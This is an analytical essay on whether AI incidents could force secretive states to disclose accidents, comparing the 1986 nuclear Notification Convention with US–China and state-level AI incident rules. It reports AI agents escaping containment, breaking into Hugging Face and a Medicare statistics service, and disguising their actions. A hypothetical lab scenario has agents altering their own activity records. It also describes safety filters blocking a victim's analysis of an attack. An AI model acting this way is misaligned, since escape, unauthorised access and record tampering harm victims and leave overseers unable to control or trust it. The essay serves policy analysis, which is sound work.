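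On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. This probably made agreement easier. Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit in Washington.

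The US and Chinese governments each published a short text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". Both texts also announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due no later than November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

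Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or names the office that would send or receive an alert. Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech on 10 November, describing a direct channel for "serious" incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public documents still did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would be reportable or what should happen after an alert.

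These gaps matter more for AI than for reactors because nobody would mistake fallout from a burning power station for an act of war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it would look to Chinese officials like an American cyberattack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

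An early message that the break-in was an accident could be very valuable. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, and the published texts give the recipient no way to check it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Over time, these might give each side some reason to believe the other's explanations.

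Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise concerns how AI is used and does not help anyone report an accident. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working or that anyone has used it.

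### How the AI rules compare with the 1986 treaty

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content | Exclusions | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification Convention | Actual or likely radioactive release that could affect safety abroad | Affected states and the IAEA | "Forthwith" | What, when and where, then technical data | Nuclear weapons; accidents with no possible effect abroad | None, apart from other countries' instruments |
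| US–China channel | "Incidents", undefined | The other government | None | Undefined | Undefined | None |
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable models | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The incident and possible remedies | Military systems; testing before release | Commission can demand documents and test models |
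| California, SB 53 | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, reasons, short description, whether use was internal | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt | Whistleblowers; lawsuits by the state |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | State office | 72 hours | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Lawsuits by the state |
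| China, network security rules | Larger network security incidents | Internet regulator, supervising ministry or police | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Effects, suspected cause and measures taken | AI harm that does not affect networks or data | State can investigate and punish |

The treaty is in one way the strictest of these rules, because it applies even when a dangerous release is only likely. Most of the AI rules apply only after harm has happened. Under California's law, a developer that loses control of a model for a week doesn't have to report it if no harm results, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way alarming enough to meet the law's threshold.

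The treaty also has an obvious recipient for reports, the IAEA. The nearest equivalent for AI is a public database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its entry on the July attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has a summary written by AI and a note that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Such a database is useful for counting incidents, but governments can read about the same incidents in newspapers.

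In 1986 the Soviet state owned the reactor, and the plant's director had to report to Moscow. American AI companies are private, so someone must tell the US government about an accident before it can warn China. California's law requires a company to report to a state office within fifteen days of discovering an incident, and the state may pass the report on to the federal government but does not have to. A Chinese company would have to tell the authorities about a serious break-in within hours. Under these rules, the Chinese government would often learn of an accident at home sooner than the US government would, though China would have no firmer duty than the United States to tell anyone else. In practice, federal agencies may hear in other ways, as they could have in July from Hugging Face's report to law enforcement.

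AI incidents have already crossed borders. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI admitted one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If a treaty worded like the Notification Convention had covered AI, the United States could have called the intrusion too minor to report, much as Russia could have done with the ruthenium cloud in 2017. Australia would then have had to rely on its own computer security staff to notice the intrusion, or on OpenAI to disclose it.

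## Could an AI accident force a secretive state to open up?

An AI accident that did visible damage abroad might push a secretive government to tell other governments privately that something had gone wrong. It probably would not make that government more open with its own citizens, and an accident that stayed inside a laboratory might never become known. No AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl has happened, so the evidence comes from older disasters and the few AI incidents that outsiders have examined.

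### Who makes the comparison, and why

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he was imagining AI systems, acting alone or for criminals, that attack energy supplies and bring down power grids or the financial system for a long time. He did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. He thought the world could recover, and that leaders other than Trump would then take notice.

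Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, places Hinton firmly among those who would slow AI development now rather than wait for such a disaster. If a huge blackout would be AI's Chernobyl, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to Three Mile Island. It alarmed people but hurt nobody, and it happened in a country where journalists and courts could demand answers.

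Others use the comparison differently. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took part by video link in a 2026 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, he said almost everyone in the field agrees that AI must not have a "Chernobyl moment". He did not say what event would count as one. Spider's Web interprets the phrase to mean both a disaster and a long loss of public trust, like the one nuclear power suffered.

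The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company considers a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell adds that this executive expects governments not to act before such a disaster. Russell has not named him, so others can't ask him how literally he meant it.

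Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) applied the Chernobyl comparison to China. It blamed the Soviet accident on simple safety failures made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling", and warned that Beijing's haste had invited disaster before.

Hinton and the unnamed executive expect a disaster to make governments act. Casper worries about trust, and the concern in *Foreign Affairs* is how an authoritarian government would handle the emergency. Whether that government would tell the truth afterwards is a separate question. It could impose strict rules on its laboratories and keep both the rules and the disaster secret.

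*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars draw on nuclear history, points out that finding a nuclear policy unlikely to work for AI is itself a useful lesson. To test the Chernobyl comparison in this way, it helps to separate the steps by which the accident is supposed to have opened up the Soviet Union:

1. People abroad notice the accident.
2. They trace it to its source.
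3. Denying it becomes costly.
4. The leaders decide to disclose it.
5. Disclosure becomes a lasting rule.

The argument is fragile because it depends on five steps. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about one time in six. But a government can skip the early steps, as Russia did when it announced the Tomsk-7 explosion before anyone abroad had detected it.

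### Would anyone abroad notice?

Chernobyl's fallout set off detectors abroad, but an AI failure inside a laboratory might only change files and use electricity. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture would look the same whether or not the staff had lost control of their models.

Foreigners are most likely to notice an AI failure when it reaches their own computers. OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, but the public found out only after the attack.

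Still, defences built for other purposes can pick up an AI accident. Companies and governments constantly watch their networks for criminals and spies, much as Sweden was monitoring its air for nuclear tests in 1986.

They can also fail in unexpected ways. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked this because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The company had to use GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. With it, staff did in hours what would usually have taken days. A hospital or a small electricity company might not have had the people or the computers to do the same.

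### Could investigators trace it?

Swedish scientists could trace the fallout to its source using its composition and the wind. Investigators of an AI accident have to establish whether AI was involved, whose system it was, and whether anyone meant to do harm.

The first of these, telling whether AI was involved, is often the easiest, because an agent can work much faster than a person. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on which disasters might lead to effective action on AI, gives the example of a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which the attackers' code changed so quickly that it clearly came from AI. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody could immediately confirm whether AI had contributed.

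Finding the owner is much harder. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attack came from a model that a company ran for its customers or one that anyone could download. OpenAI had to name itself as the owner, and even then the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents had got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attribution of a 2025 hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude also came from Anthropic.

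A developer in a secretive state may not come forward. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* discusses this problem in the case of an epidemic started with AI's help. The company whose model gave the advice might not have kept the conversation, might prefer to hide it, or might see only a harmless-looking part of the work if the person used several accounts and models. The virus might not show that AI had helped design it. Even without this complication, scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.

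Models that anyone can download also make it unclear which state should answer for an accident, whereas a reactor has one operator and stays in one place. If a company in Brazil runs a Chinese model on rented computers in Ireland and loses control of it, the three governments could each say that another was responsible.

Intent matters because an accident with AI can look exactly like an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" only after OpenAI had come forward. He could accept this from an American company he knew, but a Chinese ministry would find it much harder to accept from an American military laboratory, as would an American agency from a Chinese one.

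### Would denial cost much?

The Soviet government could not have denied the Chernobyl accident for long, but Russia denied any part in the ruthenium cloud of 2017 and faced few consequences. AI accidents will usually be closer to the ruthenium case. Even if the damage is obvious, a government can plausibly blame criminals, foreign spies or faulty equipment, since all of these cause real failures every year.

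How much a state loses by denying an accident also depends on whether ordinary people feel the harm. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two cyberattacks that did not involve capable AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. This was the more technically impressive attack, but it made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, which made the attack harder to ignore than the Ukrainian one.

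Silence can also be dangerous, because an AI accident can look like an attack. A country that thinks someone has attacked its power grid might well retaliate, so a government whose AI system had caused the failure would have a strong reason to explain quickly. This is probably the best reason to expect disclosure, but it favours a confidential message to the other government, which would not inform citizens.

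### Would leaders disclose it, and would the change last?

Leaders can only disclose what they know. An AI laboratory's director would have as much reason to play down bad news as the director at Chernobyl had. The laboratory's director might also have less evidence of what had happened, since AI agents at OpenAI sometimes disguised what they had done.

A modern government may, however, be able to blame someone else. The Soviet state had designed, built and operated its own reactor. If a private company causes an AI accident, the government can reveal it, punish the company and present itself as the protector of the public. Hu Jintao did something similar with his own officials during SARS. The government would then risk little by disclosing the accident, but it would not disclose its own responsibility for it.

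Governments everywhere want to hear sooner about failures in their laboratories, so an AI accident could easily have the same result as SARS did in China, where the government got faster reports but the press gained no lasting freedom.

### A failure inside a state laboratory

Suppose a military laboratory is testing AI agents that look for weaknesses in foreign networks. One weekend the agents escape their test environment, take over several hundred of the laboratory's machines and alter the records of their actions. On Monday the staff cut the power. Nobody is hurt, and nothing has reached the internet.

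Nobody abroad would have anything to measure, so other countries would depend on someone inside to reveal the accident. The director has to explain a lost week, and can blame an equipment fault. His superiors would find that hard to disprove, because the agents have altered the records. The main victims of secrecy could be people doing similar work in the same country, as they were after the Leningrad accident of 1975. Another laboratory, not knowing about the accident, might run the same test with its machines connected to the internet.

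A treaty worded like the Notification Convention would probably not help, because the government could say that the machines were isolated and that no harm abroad was likely. A defector might reveal the truth years later, as one did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. But Moscow kept denying that programme, even to governments that knew about it.

The few officials who knew could also wrongly conclude that the danger was small. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* observes that people often treat near misses as reassurance. Because no war followed when Cold War commanders almost launched nuclear weapons, they conclude that the danger was never serious. The laboratory's managers could make a similar argument, since the staff cut the power in time.

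This kind of accident therefore seems very unlikely to open up a secretive state. It might make the laboratory safer if the director's superiors learn enough to insist on changes.

### A power cut in several countries

Suppose a state-backed company loses control of AI agents during a test, and they spread through maintenance software used by electricity companies in four neighbouring countries. The power fails for most of a week. Some hospitals run out of fuel for their generators, and people die.

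Everyone would notice the accident's effects at once without knowing the cause. Engineers would first consider faulty equipment and then sabotage. Within days, investigators might recognise from the speed of the activity that AI agents were behind it, and trace the commands to rented computers in a fifth country. People would suspect whichever government had a motive, even though it might not be responsible.

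The government responsible might find matching records at the company. If its neighbours were preparing to retaliate, it would probably tell them privately that there had been an accident. The neighbours might keep this secret to avoid revealing how they had investigated or to protect the relationship, much as the CIA kept quiet about the explosion near Kyshtym for its own reasons. Citizens in all the affected countries could hear only that defective software was to blame.

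| Step | Chernobyl, 1986 | Failure inside a laboratory | Power cut in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed abroad | Within two days | Probably never | At once |
| Traced to its source | Within hours of the alarm at Forsmark | No | Perhaps, after weeks, and disputed |
| Denial costly | Yes | No | Yes, if others suspect an attack |
| Leaders disclose | Partly, and late | No | Probably in private; in public if they can blame a company |
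| Lasting rule | Two treaties; wider openness had other causes | None | Possibly a duty to warn other governments |

A public admission would be more likely if the government's own citizens had lost power too. Even then, the effects of a blackout would not last as long as Chernobyl's. Soviet newspapers could still print maps of contaminated land in 1989, but a blackout would leave nothing similar to map after the electricity returned. Families of the dead would keep asking questions, but the rest of the public might soon lose interest.

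Not everyone would blame AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* predicts that people would usually respond to an AI-aided attack on infrastructure by buying more AI for defence, and that during an international crisis the public would direct its anger at a hostile government. Anthropic also argued for using AI in defence after attackers misused its model in the 2025 campaign. The argument is reasonable, since Hugging Face used AI to detect and study the attack on its systems, but it gives governments little reason to release information.

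A blackout could still produce an agreement. It would meet some of the five conditions that seem to have helped after other disasters, because the harm would cross borders and experts have already proposed rules. But there would be no trusted international institution, and perhaps no agreement on the cause. The most one could reasonably expect soon afterwards is a narrow duty to warn neighbours about accidents that threaten electricity, water or banking.

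### The case for optimism

The optimistic case starts from politicians' fear for their own lives. *Warning shots*, a short essay written after the attack on Hugging Face, argues that people compare AI with the wrong disasters. Politicians could usually wait for something like Chernobyl before acting, because their own lives were not at risk. A single AI accident could kill everyone, including politicians, and once they understand this they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, so on this view they don't need a disaster to take AI seriously.

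An authoritarian leader may have even more reason than an elected one to fear a machine that ignores orders. But shared fear did not overcome secrecy in the nuclear case, which partly undermines the argument. By the essay's own account, Washington and Moscow both said after 1945 that they wanted complete disarmament but could not agree on the details. One of those details was inspection, which Moscow refused for decades. One reader of the essay also doubted that people form such beliefs by reasoning. The reader thought they would need something vivid, though a realistic story or film might do instead of a real catastrophe.

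Existing contacts are a more solid reason for hope. In 1986, contacts between scientists helped bring American seismometers to Kazakhstan. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that Chinese and American experts have been meeting unofficially for years to discuss AI and international security, and considers China's leading AI developers increasingly willing to discuss governance in public. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had earlier announced plans for an AI incident line. They argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis.

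Contacts of this kind would help a leader who already wanted to be more open, as Gorbachev did before the reactor exploded. An AI accident could help a future Chinese reformer win the argument for openness, as Chernobyl helped Gorbachev, but it is hard to see how an accident could produce a reformer.

### The case for pessimism

Although Chernobyl was a civilian power station, the weapons ministry fought to protect its secrets. Military and civilian AI are much harder to separate, because the same model can be used to repair a company's software or break into a foreign ministry. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, about 80,000 US military personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses AI to speed up the choice of targets. An enemy could learn something about how such a system works from any honest account of a serious failure. The Soviet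 Union hid the 1979 anthrax leak for a similar reason.

Rivalry gives governments more reason to hide AI accidents. Tsinghua CISS warns that if governments see every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when it is most necessary. A government that admits an accident reveals that its laboratory is careless, but it may be more afraid that the admission could show its models are more capable than its rival thought.

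A disaster could also strengthen the agencies that keep secrets. A contributor to the online discussion *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* recalls that the attacks of September 2001 led to a war in the wrong country and to much larger budgets and powers for American intelligence agencies. Another thinks that an AI disaster might either slow AI development or speed it up. Governments already treat AI partly as a security matter. Tsinghua CISS describes two American directives of June 2026 that place AI safety within national security. This may bring more money and expertise to AI safety, but the officials who receive accident reports would then often be people whose job is to classify information.

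Even a government that wanted to be candid might struggle to explain an AI accident. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point by contrasting AI with aviation and spaceflight. After three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking pipe and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly why it happened. The contrast is somewhat too harsh, because investigators did reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents did and why. But Soviet and foreign experts needed six years to agree on the main causes at Chernobyl, and they understood reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models.

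For these reasons, a secretive state is unlikely to open up publicly after an AI accident, at least if the accident involves military systems or happens during a dispute between governments. The reasons apply less to private warnings between governments, which can leave out technical details and may prevent a war.

### When the secretive party is a company or a democracy

The best-documented AI accident so far happened at an American company, and the victim disclosed it before the company did. The *Foreign Affairs* article, however, treats mishandled disasters as an authoritarian problem. A company cannot arrest journalists or close a city to foreigners, and courts can order it to hand over documents. But it can legally keep much secret to protect its products, and its managers may fear lawsuits and losing investors as much as Soviet managers feared the party.

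Russell says most heads of leading AI companies admit in private that the risks are enormous, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the one who has said publicly that he wishes he could stop. If that is accurate, the public already hears a milder account of the danger than the companies' leaders give in private. Part of the reason, according to Russell, is that executives believe their investors would replace them if they stopped alone.

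Democracies also keep military secrets. Futurism's *Blast Radius* reports that an American strike destroyed a primary school in Iran in the early hours of the conflict, killing more than 160 people, dozens of them children. The US military has refused to say whether it used AI to plan the strike, perhaps for operational reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AI played any part, and they would know no more if an AI system had picked the wrong building. Similarly, the United States insisted in 1986 that the Notification Convention should not oblige anyone to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

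A democracy has more ways to bring out the facts afterwards. American reporters can keep asking about the school, members of Congress can demand a briefing, and a later government can release the files without the state having to collapse first. But these methods are slow, and they would do little for a neighbouring country in the first days of a blackout, when it needed to know whether it was under attack.

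### Waiting for a disaster or writing the rules now

Some people who expect governments to act only after a catastrophe have come to hope for one. *Warning shots* calls this grim, and raises the prospect of having to tell the public that experts had let some of them die because they thought everyone was too stupid to understand otherwise. The moral objection is strong enough by itself, but there are also practical objections.

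There may never be an AI disaster that prompts reform. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers epidemics, cyberattacks and several military uses of AI, and concludes that quite possibly none would lead to an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a system capable of killing everyone would not first make a clumsy mistake that people survived, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. COVID-19 killed millions, and many experts thought it might have escaped from a laboratory, but governments did not agree to ban the riskiest virus experiments worldwide.

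According to the same page, though, a shock can help people who are ready for one. It gives the unhappy example of some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before September 2001, and who used that month's attacks as their opportunity even though Iraq had not carried them out.

The Notification Convention is a better example of preparation, and it counts somewhat against both sides of this debate. Before Chernobyl, preparation had produced only voluntary guidelines, which Moscow could ignore. But because the guidelines existed, governments could quickly turn much of their text into law after the accident. People who want openness about AI should therefore write rules now, even if they doubt governments will adopt them soon.

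*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require companies to report harm and let citizens report it too, and says that the United States and China would both have to join. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses when an incident should become an international matter, drawing on the Notification Convention, the health regulations and the rules for investigating air crashes. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, October 2026) reports that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Such a body might in time become the trusted institution that AI lacks.

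Near misses matter most for the laboratory scenario because they leave no damage for outsiders to find. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' arrangements, including whether reporting rules explicitly cover near misses and whether officials have published records of how they handled specific incidents. The second test is harder for a secretive state, which can require its laboratories to report every near miss and still publish nothing.

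Governments could also reduce the consequences of reporting an accident honestly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that Chinese and European approaches to AI emergencies share many goals. It also argues that companies share information more quickly under the European principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. An international version of that principle could let a government report an accident without accepting blame for it. Victims might object, as Luxembourg's expert did in 1986 when the drafters left liability aside, but they would at least be warned.

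A treaty on AI would also have to require developers to keep records that their own agents cannot alter, and to store copies where the laboratory's director cannot delete them. Without such records, even an honest government might be unable to tell its neighbours whether an accident was its own. The nuclear drafters could leave out this requirement because they relied, whether they meant to or not, on radiation detectors in other countries.
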